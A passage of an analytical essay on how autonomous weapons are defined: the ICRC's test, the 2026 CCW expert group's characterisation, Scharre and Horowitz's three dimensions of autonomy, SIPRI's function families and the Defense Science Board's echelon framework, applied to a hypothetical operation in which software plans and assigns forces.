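This lack of knowledge is the ICRC's main legal concern. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do what is feasible to check that the target is military, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties depend on information about a particular place and time. A staff that sends out a Harpy can estimate the danger to civilians across the search area,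 but it can't weigh the harm from hitting a radar it doesn't know about.

The ICRC can define autonomous weapons broadly because it puts the prohibitions in separate rules. If the definition also served as a ban, it would need to be narrow. The ICRC's 2021 position called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. It proposed that armed forces could use the rest within limits, for example on the types of target, the area and the duration. A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode would be an autonomous weapon that navies could keep using. The ICRC made much the same demands in November 2026, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

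### The case for the test

The best argument for the ICRC's definition is that, like the loop terms, it doesn't depend on any particular technology. It covers both a land mine and a drone that recognises vehicles with a neural network, and a manufacturer cannot avoid it by showing that its software is too simple to count as intelligent. A definition based on sophistication would need rewriting whenever engineers revised their idea of what counts as sophisticated.

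It also lets governments draw on experience with older weapons. The United States has had weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank. One of its examples is the Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology submunition. The US Army designed a missile to carry six of these to a group of armoured vehicles that people had chosen, where each submunition would search for, select and attack its own vehicle. The engineers therefore had to deal with many of the questions that now arise about drone swarms, such as how far a weapon may search, long before anyone used machine learning to select targets.

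The definition also focuses on attacks, the acts that the law of war regulates most closely. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and its rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians apply to those acts. A Reaper that flies home by itself after losing its link harms nobody by doing so, and the ICRC's definition does not cover that kind of autonomy. The Air Force's control levels, by contrast, are of little use to a military lawyer judging whether a strike would be lawful.

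The US government and the campaigners seeking a treaty it opposes define autonomous weapons in similar terms, so they can argue about the same weapons. The Pentagon's directive defines them by their ability to select and engage targets, not by their technological sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A joint statement by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, published by Human Rights Watch, describes them as systems that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input".

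The definition has two main weaknesses. It covers weapons that navies and air defence units have relied on for decades and don't intend to give up, so their governments have an interest in narrowing it. Like the phrase "a human in the loop", it also doesn't account for how much of the target selection was done by software before an officer approved the shot.

### From the ICRC to the United Nations

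Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as land mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He based the talks on a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round.

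The ICRC directly influenced the wording. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes how delegations spent the last day of a September 2025 session on new ICRC wording about the critical functions. By December, the draft concerned systems that could "identify, select, and engage" a target, whereas the ICRC uses only two verbs. Governments still dispute whether "identify" adds anything.

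The December version is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and paragraph 25 contains the agreed characterisation. The diplomats avoided the word "definition" to leave room for changes.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Paragraph 25, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
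| What it does | Can identify, select and engage a target | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
| Role of people | No intervention by a human operator in carrying out these tasks | No intervention by a human being operating the system |
| Loss of life | Absent from the main sentence; a system that can also be used without killing still counts | In the main sentence, which concerns engagement that "results in loss of life"; a sub-paragraph deals with effects |
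| Targets described beforehand | Still counts if a person sets the target's parameters | Still counts if a person sets a category of targets; a "specific group of targets" chosen by people is a separate and disputed case |
| Later changes | Allowed | Allowed |

The December draft was provisional, because the group had agreed that no part was final until every part was. Many of its provisions on control and responsibility survived in some form, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version drops the December draft's references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and it narrows the relevant law from international law in general to the law of war. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced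 fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a recording of a preparatory meeting for that conference.

### Capability instead of purpose

Before the group adopted the report, the Chair recorded several understandings of paragraph 25. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. Whether a system belongs in the category therefore depends on what it can do, not on what it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

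The primary function of the ship's defensive gun is to shoot down missiles, which have nobody on board. But if its automatic mode can also hit a crewed aircraft, the gun can kill without human intervention, and by the Chair's account that capability is enough to meet the definition. The Pentagon's directive instead exempts certain uses of the gun from its senior review. The main sentence of paragraph 25 also seems to cover the gun when the captain has switched it to command mode, because the automatic mode is still available. It is less clear whether a remotely piloted drone becomes "capable" when its manufacturer could make it autonomous with a software update.

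The emphasis on capability also resolves most of the difficulty with the word "lethal". Stop Killer Robots has argued for removing the word because lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. Without clarification, the September wording might exclude a munition that destroyed an unattended radar and killed nobody. The Chair said that the main sentence and the sub-paragraph on effects form a single package, so a system that can kill stays in the category even when it is used without killing. His statement helps interpret the text, but governments adopted only the text.

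According to a United Nations transcript from 31 August, Nigeria called paragraph 25 of the report clear, functional and technologically neutral. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that the paragraph is only descriptive. It also said that the report's references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards or require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

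### Weapons in a network

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" is harder to assess. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase has the same meaning and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. The legal scholar Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the EJIL: Talk! international law blog. He argues that the old phrase limited the system to parts that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so under the old phrase the station would not be part of the weapon system. The old phrase lasted until the summer. The Chair's draft quoted in Sari's working paper on target selection (2026) still required "functionally integrated technological components".

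"Operating together" may describe a much looser arrangement. Suppose that on the first night of the coastal operation, a drone's radar finds a truck, a program at headquarters classifies it as a launcher, and an uncrewed aircraft fires. On the second night, a satellite finds the truck and a program on the aircraft classifies it. The components that identify, select and engage the target change from night to night, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon system in advance.

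Sari adds that the word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, it might cover a sensor or an analysis program because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member governments to review the legality of new weapons, so on that reading they might have to review equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he thinks it is unclear whether the diplomats intended it.

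### Software that assigns forces

Even on this broad reading, the characterisation leaves out most software that commands forces, because a lethal autonomous weapon system must include a weapon and the combination must engage a target. For example, the joint force commander could allow the planning tool to issue orders without an officer's approval. The tool could then send two fighter squadrons against the northern radars and move the jamming squadron behind them, while the pilots identify each target and an officer approves each shot. This force would contain no lethal autonomous weapon system, although software would be commanding forces.

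By contrast, a captain who launches one Harpy at a stretch of coast uses a weapon that fits the characterisation. The captain has delegated the choice of one radar, while the general has delegated the movement of three squadrons and perhaps the course of the campaign. The ICRC's test concerns engagement authority, so it covers the captain's delegation but not the general's.

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that some people want the Geneva talks to cover decision-support systems, which use AI to inform targeting decisions made by people. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza. Supporters of including them argue that they raise similar legal and ethical concerns, and that the expert group's mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, could be wider than the weapons themselves. SIPRI concluded that the characterisation in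 the rolling text at the time would not cover these systems. The programme for the September 2026 session in Geneva, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists a lunchtime side event run by two non-governmental organisations with military AI beyond weapons in its title.

Sari's reading of "operating together" might cover a targeting program that passes coordinates straight to an autonomous weapon. It would probably not cover a program that only decided which squadron should fly north, because that program doesn't identify, select or engage targets. To be covered, it would have to be linked to weapons that do.

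### Clauses that come close to command

Several measures in the December draft use the language of command, but they apply only to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so they would not affect the crewed squadrons. They might still constrain a planning tool that sends out autonomous weapons, such as one that assigns forty loitering munitions to search the coast for launchers and radars.

Under the draft, governments would limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapons can undertake autonomously. If the limit applies to each weapon separately, a tool could limit every munition to one target and twenty minutes and still start forty attacks. If it applies to the whole operation, somebody has to set a total, which is closer to deciding how much force to commit. The phrase "scale of the operation" favours the second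 reading. But the limit is meant to let the people responsible for the weapons anticipate and control their effects, and the draft doesn't state that a person must choose the numbers. An officer might meet the requirement by understanding and accepting limits the tool had calculated.

Under another clause, a lethal autonomous weapon system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission. A munition that widened its own search area would breach this clause. If the planning tool widened the area from headquarters, a breach would depend on whether the tool counts as part of the weapon system. Under the December wording it probably would not, like the weather station, because the munitions can fly without it, and there would be no breach. Under the September wording it might count as one of the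 components operating together, and a person would then have to intervene. The change in wording, which diplomats made for other reasons, might therefore affect whether software can redirect weapons that are already in the air.

Türkiye has stated on record that it does not read paragraph 36(d), the adopted version of this clause, as ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. A commander could exploit that reading by authorising very wide parameters. For example, an order to keep the coastal network disabled for ten days would leave almost every later decision to software without any change to the parameters.

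The draft comes closest to the subject in its wording on the chain of command. It would have governments operate these weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control" and include a human assessment of legal obligations. A later paragraph, on accountability, refers to a responsible chain of "human command and control". Suppose the joint force commander and the squadron leader are people, but software does the air component's tasking between them. On a strict reading, the chain is broken because one link is not human. A looser reading requires only a human commander at the top who answers for everything below. That fits the paragraph's purpose of ensuring that investigators can hold someone accountable, but it would also allow software to direct every unit between the commander and the weapon.

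The draft also calls for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This rule would apply only to people who work with autonomous weapons. The staff of a headquarters without such weapons would not have to follow it, even though it would also be sensible for a commander reading the planning tool's three courses of action.

### Whether other law covers command

Defenders of the narrow definition reply that other law already governs command. The December draft restates that the law of war covers all means and methods of warfare "regardless of the technology used", and that it places obligations on states and individuals and "not on machines". Its general part also includes the long-standing rule that, in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Russia told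 the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

The reply is strong where a planning decision leads to an attack. Suppose the tool could rank either the command post or a radar first, with about the same military advantage, and the command post is next to the clinic. Additional Protocol I requires attackers who have such a choice to pick the target that is likely to endanger civilians least. The people who plan the attack still have this duty when they use software. Commanders must also prevent and punish violations by their forces, and a court can convict a commander who knew of crimes and did nothing. Many of the wrongs that planning software could cause would therefore already be illegal, even if no law defined planning software.

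The reply is much weaker for decisions that lead to no unlawful attack. If the tool moves the jamming squadron away too early, the enemy may shoot down the transports. If it sends fighters close to a neighbour's border, it may widen the war. The rules on attacks hardly address either decision. A commander's right to move a squadron comes from national law and doctrine, through arrangements such as operational control and tactical control. Armed forces wrote these arrangements for human commanders. A government could forbid software to hold tactical control, but nothing in the Geneva drafts would require it to.

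The law of war also mainly regulates the result and the care people take, and it doesn't clearly require a person to make the decision. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to be "under a command responsible" for the conduct of its subordinates. A general who let software issue the orders, but supervised it and answered for it, could claim to meet this requirement.

Governments that want special rules for autonomous weapons but not for software that commands forces face a further difficulty, because everything in the reply is also true of autonomous weapons. The law of war already applies to them, and the people who launch them are already responsible. Russia and the United States are consistent in concluding that neither the weapons nor the software needs new binding rules. In March 2026 ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reported the Chair's account of the opposing view, that the weapons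 expose gaps in accountability. A government that sees such gaps with weapons needs a separate reason to disregard them when software commands forces.

Definitions based on critical functions may leave out planning software because people still carry out the attacks it plans. A pilot can refuse an order to bomb a clinic, whereas a Harpy has no pilot who could refuse. This reason holds only when the pilot can see what is wrong with the order. If the fault lies in the plan, a pilot who sees one radar cannot tell that the operation is aimed at the wrong part of the network. The other reason is practical, since a treaty on every program that influences the movement of forces might cover fuel planning, weather forecasts and repair schedules. The governments in Geneva took three years to agree on a description of weapons alone.

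### The Review Conference's decision

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

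The conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. It pointed out that the month before, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had backed a call to negotiate.

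The characterisation in paragraph 25 may change during those two years, since it is without prejudice to future understandings. A government could propose adding software that assigns autonomous weapons to areas and tasks, using the phrase "operating together" as a starting point. The proposal would need the consent of the governments that had references to design and development removed in September. To add software that assigns only crewed units, the proposing government would first have to persuade them that the subject belongs in talks about autonomous weapons.

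## Treating autonomy as three separate dimensions

Disagreement over the word "autonomous" has complicated the Geneva talks from the start. In a 2014 post for Just Security, Scharre described a strong sense of confusion at the first round, that May, about what the participants were discussing. He returned to the problem in February 2015, in the article that gives the usual definitions of the loop terms and in a working paper with the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that people use one word for at least three different things:

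- The command relationship between person and machine, which the terms in, on and out of the loop describe.
- The sophistication of the machine. Some people call a device automatic if it responds mechanically to a simple input, as a trip wire does, and automated if it follows more complex rules, as a programmable thermostat does. They keep "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could predict their behaviour by reading the code.
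- The function, meaning the task or decision that the machine takes over.

### Pairs that differ in one dimension

A machine can change in one of these dimensions and stay the same in the others. Scharre compares a land mine with a toaster, which is just as simple and also works unsupervised once somebody has set it. They differ only in function, which is why the mine is more dangerous. The two modes of a warship's gun differ only in the command relationship. An old mechanical thermostat and one that learns its owner's habits both control the heating unsupervised and differ only in sophistication.

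A land mine and an older cruise missile are alike only in that nobody can call them back. The missile is far more sophisticated, since it follows its route by measuring the ground beneath it with a radar altimeter and comparing the result with a stored map. But the mine has the more worrying function, because it explodes under whoever comes along, whereas people choose the place the missile will hit.

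Scharre and Horowitz also compare two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM, an American missile, has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Its sensor need not be better than the HARM's, but the HARM has no time to search, so a crew that fired one without a particular radar in mind would waste it. The crew selects the radar for a HARM, while the Harpy selects its own, mainly because the two weapons differ in speed and endurance.

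The HARM also shows that two of the dimensions, the command relationship and the machine's sophistication, can only be assessed for a particular function. The missile steers itself to the radar, so people are out of the loop for homing, but the crew was in the loop for choosing the target. An analyst therefore has to identify the function first, then ask how the machine performs it and what people can do in the meantime.

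In practice the dimensions affect one another. Scharre and Horowitz quote a warning from Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, that a supervisor may have little real power to override a robot, partly because they may not have access to the information behind its decision. Giving the ship's gun faster and more opaque software would on paper change only its sophistication, but it might also leave the sailor unable to supervise it.

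### Why people talk past each other

The best argument for the framework is that it explains disputes over definitions that seem to be disputes over weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), sorts official definitions in much the same way. It places the American and Human Rights Watch definitions under the command relationship, the British one under the machine's capabilities, and the ICRC and Swiss ones under the tasks the machine performs.

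The Harpy is autonomous under the ICRC's definition but was not under the British one, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the Harpy is autonomous while agreeing on everything it does. Boulanin and Verbruggen concede that the grouping is rough. The American definition also names two functions, selecting and engaging targets.

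Asking which tasks a machine can perform by itself gives such officials something they can check. Scharre considers "full autonomy" meaningless, because no machine could perform every military task by itself. He prefers to ask whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular task. In 2015 he judged that aircraft without a communications link could already carry out surveillance, jamming and strikes on pre-programmed fixed targets, but that striking targets of opportunity would require a human in the loop. On that judgement, the joint force commander could have sent an uncrewed aircraft through heavy jamming to attack the four fixed radars, but not the six launchers.

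Others have taken up the approach. Boulanin and Verbruggen used it for their study and advised diplomats to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a category. In 2021, CNAS cited scholars who wanted "function-based understandings of autonomy in the military context". The Geneva experts adopted the approach only in part. Their 2026 text is still about a category of weapon, but describes it by the functions the weapon can perform.

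Boulanin and Verbruggen also cite Stensson and Jansson, who reject the word "autonomy" because it implies qualities that no technology can have. This objection does little to weaken the framework, since an engineer can ask which functions are automated without using the word. Scharre and Horowitz themselves suggest replacing "autonomous weapons" with "self-targeted weapons" and "semi-autonomous weapons" with "human-targeted weapons".

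### Functions without an order

The framework's weakness is that its most useful dimension, the functions a machine performs, is only a list. The other two dimensions are ordered, with the command relationship running from more human involvement to less and sophistication running, if vaguely, from simple to complex. For the use of force, Scharre and Horowitz name acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing targets, aiming, selecting specific targets, ranking them, timing the shot, homing and detonation. They add that these functions differ in importance, but they provide no scale for comparing them.

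Scharre and Horowitz classify weapons by who selects the specific targets. In air combat beyond visual range, a computer detects the enemy aircraft and the pilot never sees it. The pilot decides whether to attack based on radar data, the aircraft's speed and altitude, and the lack of a friendly identification signal. The missile may then fly to a point in the sky and start searching for a target only once it arrives. Software performs most of these steps, but Scharre and Horowitz call the missile semi-autonomous because a person decided which aircraft to attack.

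That choice rests not only on the three dimensions but also on a judgement that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because it would miss what is new. The ICRC started from the same functions and made the opposite choice. The framework makes that disagreement easier to see but cannot settle it.

The list could also include planning or the assignment of forces. Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous system as any machine, "whether hardware or software", that performs a task by itself once activated, which would cover a program that assigns tasks to squadrons. The closest example in either primer to software with authority over forces is a program that schedules repairs on Hong Kong's subway, which their source describes as a boss that deploys engineers. But they present it under sophistication, as an example of artificial intelligence in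 a narrow field, and don't discuss the fact that it assigns people to jobs. Nearly all the functions they examine belong to a weapon or a vehicle.

### SIPRI's five families

Boulanin and Verbruggen produced a broader list by recording the autonomous functions of 381 military systems, excluding guided munitions. Of these systems, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. Many systems appear in more than one family.

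| Family | Number of systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Navigating, taking off and landing, following a soldier |
| Targeting | 154 | Identifying, tracking, ranking and sometimes attacking targets |
| Intelligence | 56 | Detecting intruders or gunfire, making maps |
| Interoperability | 55 | Flying in formation, sharing tasks within a swarm |
| Health management | 42 | Recharging, diagnosing faults |

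Boulanin and Verbruggen then sorted the targeting systems by command relationship, which showed differences that a count of "autonomous weapons" would have hidden. In 50 systems, software helped to find targets and a person decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and most of these defended ships, bases or vehicles. For 31, public sources did not make clear whether the system could attack by itself. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems that passed on what they found.

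The table ranks the families by how common they are rather than by importance. The counts are also uncertain, because manufacturers may not advertise that a robot can diagnose its own faults. An earlier working paper, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016), roughly ranked the families by importance. It called the use of force the most critical family and reported growing agreement that the real concerns lay there and in battlefield intelligence. It described mobility, health management and interoperability as "operational functions" that cause less legal difficulty.

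Some of those less troubling functions come close to command. Under interoperability, Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a US Navy research project on swarms of boats. Its developers wanted the software to spot threatening vessels and assign boats to trail them, which is a small-scale form of assigning units to tasks. In a 2016 exercise, 13 boats identified, surrounded and harassed an intruding vessel under one human supervisor. The study also describes hierarchical swarm control, in which "squad"-level software directs the individual machines and a higher-level controller directs the squads. The same category includes two drones that merely keep formation.

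The study has no separate family for planning. Its glossary defines the targeting cycle to include strategic goals, the ranking of targets and the assignment of weapons to them, but the figure of 154 covers targeting only at the tactical level. The dataset consists of weapon systems and unarmed robots, so a planning program on a headquarters computer would not appear in it. Boulanin and Verbruggen still advised diplomats to look beyond targeting, at swarms and intelligence processing, and to ask what human control means when weapons operate in a large swarm.

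### Ranking functions by what they commit

Ranking the functions would require additional measures of what each one puts at stake. Scharre and Horowitz suggest some at the end of their paper, where they observe that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on whether it can move, how large an area it covers, how cluttered its surroundings are, whether it attacks objects or people, and how much it can destroy. Scharre and Sayler (2016) also stress the freedom of future weapons to select targets over a wide area.

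Those measures suit weapons better than planning tools, which have no warhead and no search area. For software that commands forces, the ranking would also need to record how many units a decision commits, for how long, whether a person can reverse it, and how many later decisions it settles. The coastal operation gives a rough illustration:

| Function given to software | Force committed | Duration | Can a person reverse it? | Later decisions it settles |
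|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a missile to a truck that an officer chose | One missile | Seconds | Hardly ever | None |
| Choosing which radar a Harpy hits | One munition | Seconds | No | None |
| Sending a squadron against the northern radars | One squadron | One night | Yes, until it attacks | Which targets the squadron can reach |
| Choosing to blind the network | Four units | Ten days | Yes, but new orders take time | Most priorities and tasks |

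The columns don't all rank the rows in the same order. The choice to blind the network comes first by size of force and length of commitment. The missile and the Harpy are the hardest to reverse, because the joint force commander can still change the plan on the third day, though not for any crews already lost. A single ranking would require deciding whether a small, irreversible act matters more than a large one that can still be corrected. The first two rows would also tie in every column except reversibility, although they differ greatly in who chose the target, so the ranking could only supplement the question of engagement authority.

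Later work adds parts of such a ranking. Caton, in a paper for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, proposes that policy treat autonomy as a function that varies in strategic and operational terms, not as a fixed property of a system. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, focus on the people who use a weapon. They conclude that people control a weapon if they make informed, conscious decisions about its use, know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and are trained on a weapon that has passed proper tests. A commander could apply the same conditions to a planning tool, but would need far more information to meet them for a ten-day plan than for one shot.

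Horowitz, one of the two authors, came closest to an ordering by scope in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), which divided lethal autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and systems for planning military operations. The Harpy is a munition. A platform would be a ship or aircraft that chooses targets and fires at them, such as a Reaper with software in place of its crew. A planning system could estimate the chance of winning, decide whether to attack, plan the operation and direct people or robots to carry out particular attacks.

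Horowitz saw little ethical difference between most autonomous munitions and existing weapons, because a person still decides to launch them. He was more concerned about platforms, and most concerned about planning systems, which might make choices or weigh risks in ways that the people carrying out the orders could not predict. In 2016 he knew of no planning system even in development, and found it hard to imagine armed forces trusting one with more than advice. Companies have since begun to market AI agents that draft courses of action for commanders.

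His three types put authority over forces on the same chart as engagement authority. But he defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets that no human has designated. A planning system that sent its orders to human pilots would not engage targets itself, so the type that worried him most might fall outside his definition.

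## Replacing levels with a division of work by echelon

In July 2012, four years before Horowitz put munitions, platforms and planning systems on one chart, a Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy. The task force proposed a framework that shows which work goes to people and which to computers at each echelon, or tier of command, and in each phase of a mission.

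The Pentagon had asked the members to find new uses for military autonomy, and they concluded that the armed forces were using too little of it. They objected to levels because they thought levels led to badly designed machines.

### The case against levels

The task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. It objected mainly that levels make designers concentrate on the computer and neglect how it will work with its operator. A programme that aims for the next level buys the functions the computer needs to reach it, and gives less attention to the displays that let an operator check whether the machine is still following the mission's priorities. When conditions change, the armed forces have to add people to make up for what the design lacks.

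Levels also suggest that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, each harder to reach than the last. The Defense Science Board instead described a continuum, from human control of every decision to broad delegation under distant supervision. It said later planners had misread Sheridan's levels, which described how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment, as milestones for development. The Pentagon's 2002 and 2005 roadmaps, with their chart of Autonomous Control Levels, fit that description.

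Finally, one machine can be at several levels at once. The drone over the coast road may hold its altitude without help, follow a route that its crew can change, and wait for approval before it fires.

This last objection rules out a single number for a whole vehicle, but it is much weaker against the four-stage profiles of Parasuraman and colleagues or NASA's function-by-function scores, which already allow several levels at once. The complaint about neglected teamwork applies more widely, because even a careful profile records how a task is divided between human and machine, not how well they keep each other informed.

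The task force itself still used the vocabulary of levels in places. Its chapter on testing refers to what must happen as "the level of autonomy increases". Its pages on satellites describe degrees of autonomy from limited to full, although the task force denies elsewhere that any fully autonomous system exists.

### Three tiers of work

The framework consists of three views of the same system. The first, the cognitive echelon view, divides the mental work of a mission among three tiers. In their briefing *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, co-chairs Murphy and Shields (2012) list the people at each tier.

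| Echelon | People | Cognitive functions | What software might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or sensor operator | Pilot, sensor operator | Moving the vehicle, running its sensors, communicating, monitoring its condition | Turn points on a route into a flight path; keep a camera on a target |
| Section or team leader | Leader and members of the team | Planning and replanning the mission; getting several vehicles to work together | Draft courses of action; notice a failure and help the team adjust |
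| Mission commander | Commander, executive officer, intelligence analysts, support staff | Understanding the wider situation, planning and deciding for it, managing contingencies | Match dozens of aircraft and their weapons to dozens of targets |

Each function can be assigned to a person, a computer, or both. The Defense Science Board task force found that most of the autonomy in existing systems was in the lowest echelon. Commanders' staffs still assigned aircraft to targets largely by hand, and the task force thought this work well suited to software that searches for the best allocation. It judged that software for mission planning and decision support had already proved itself in the laboratory but was underused by the armed forces. The framework therefore also serves as a list of candidates for automation, which includes every function that people still perform. A lawyer might read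 that list differently, because a commander may have deliberately left some of those functions to people.

The Defense Science Board rejects as a fallacy planners' hope that one person could supervise several drones, much as an air traffic controller handles several airliners. When an airliner gets into trouble, its pilot deals with the problem. A drone has no pilot on board, so its supervisor must suddenly fly a damaged aircraft, perhaps without knowing what has gone wrong. In the framework's terms, the supervisor has moved up to the team tier but is still responsible for every vehicle beneath it. A Pentagon research programme had shown one operator controlling four aircraft in normal conditions, but it hadn't explored what would happen after a serious failure.

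### Phases and trade-offs

The mission dynamics view divides a mission into three phases. During initiation, software might plan routes, prepare for contingencies and handle take-off, while people might set how much authority the machine may receive and within what limits. During implementation, software can watch for failed actions or new events that make part of the plan obsolete. During termination, it can sort the data it has collected, fly home and land. The initiative may pass between people and computers from one phase to the next.

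The third view concerns the whole system's performance. The task force compares autonomy to a balloon, which a designer can inflate to add capacity but which can burst if the designer neglects any of five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What the designer balances | Possible gain | Possible unintended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimal performance and resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | A brittle system that fails when surprised |
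| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | Balanced use of computing power | The system is stuck with a wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralised and distributed action | Actions that suit each echelon | High costs of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local and global views | Detail balanced against breadth | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, and risks managed to suit the mission | Collaboration breaks down |

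Much of the evidence comes from drones in Iraq and Afghanistan. To illustrate fitness, the Defense Science Board describes a fleet that planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air. Demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it was not unusual for one patrol to need 170 people. To illustrate perspectives, the Board reports that the extra data from the Predator drone required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of what the drone collected reached soldiers on foot. These examples show that adding capacity can add work, but not that the framework would have prevented it, because the task force applied its categories after the fact and tested no design against them.

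### Software that plans for a team of pilots

The framework works best when a machine replaces a leader but not the aircrew. Suppose four crewed fighters attack the two northern radars on the first night of the coastal operation, and planning software does much of the flight leader's work.

| Echelon | Initiation | Implementation | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | People set the hour and the limits on the software | People decide whether to call off the raid | People judge whether the radars need another strike |
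| Team leader | Software sends two aircraft to distract the radars and two to attack | Software reassigns the roles when one aircraft turns back | Software sets the order in which the aircraft return |
| Vehicle operator | Pilots take off | Pilots fly, identify the radars and release the missiles | Pilots land |

The middle row shows that software directs the team. The Autonomous Control Levels would give these aircraft no score, because they have pilots. Under the ICRC's definition, the raid would involve no autonomous weapon. In the loop terms, a human would be in the loop for every shot. In the table of twelve decisions, the software takes over after row 8, where the air component's planners give the squadron its task, and stops before row 11, where a pilot fires or holds fire. If drones replaced the fighters and landed themselves, only the bottom row would need to change.

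But the word "software" in a cell does not show whether the flight leader had to approve the new roles, could only veto them, or learned of them by radio. The task force allows a function to be shared but offers no terms for describing how. Sheridan's levels supply those terms, so an analyst could write "level 5" or "level 7" in each cell of the middle row. The Pentagon could therefore follow most of the advice without giving up levels, provided that each level referred to one function in one phase.

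The entry for the pilots also needs care, because Murphy and Shields combine sensors and weapons in a single function. A pilot who chose the target and a pilot who only released a missile on an officer's order would look the same at that tier. The framework leaves the details that determine whether a person holds engagement authority to the designer.

### Where the tiers stop

As the task force describes it, the highest tier, the mission commander's, covers roughly rows 7 and 8 of the twelve decisions, in which planners match weapons to targets and assign tasks to squadrons. The joint force commander's decisions in rows 1 to 4, including the choice to blind the air defence network, have no tier of their own.

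If an analyst stretched the top tier to include the joint force commander, it would cover both the officer in charge of one night's raid and the general who has committed four units for ten days, and a note that "software plans for the mission commander" could refer to either. The limit makes sense because the assignment was to study how the Pentagon could use autonomous systems in missions, mostly those of unmanned vehicles. The tiers differ in how much each person controls, so adding campaign and theatre tiers above them would be easy in principle.

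Of the other two views, the trade-offs would apply to a campaign better than the three phases. A campaign has no take-off or landing, and its staff is usually planning one operation while carrying out another, so the phases would overlap. The trade-offs would still be recognizable. For example, a planning tool that kept sending squadrons north after the enemy had moved its launchers south would clearly be stuck with a wrong plan. At that tier, several nights of raids might be wasted before anyone noticed the mistake.

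### Seven myths

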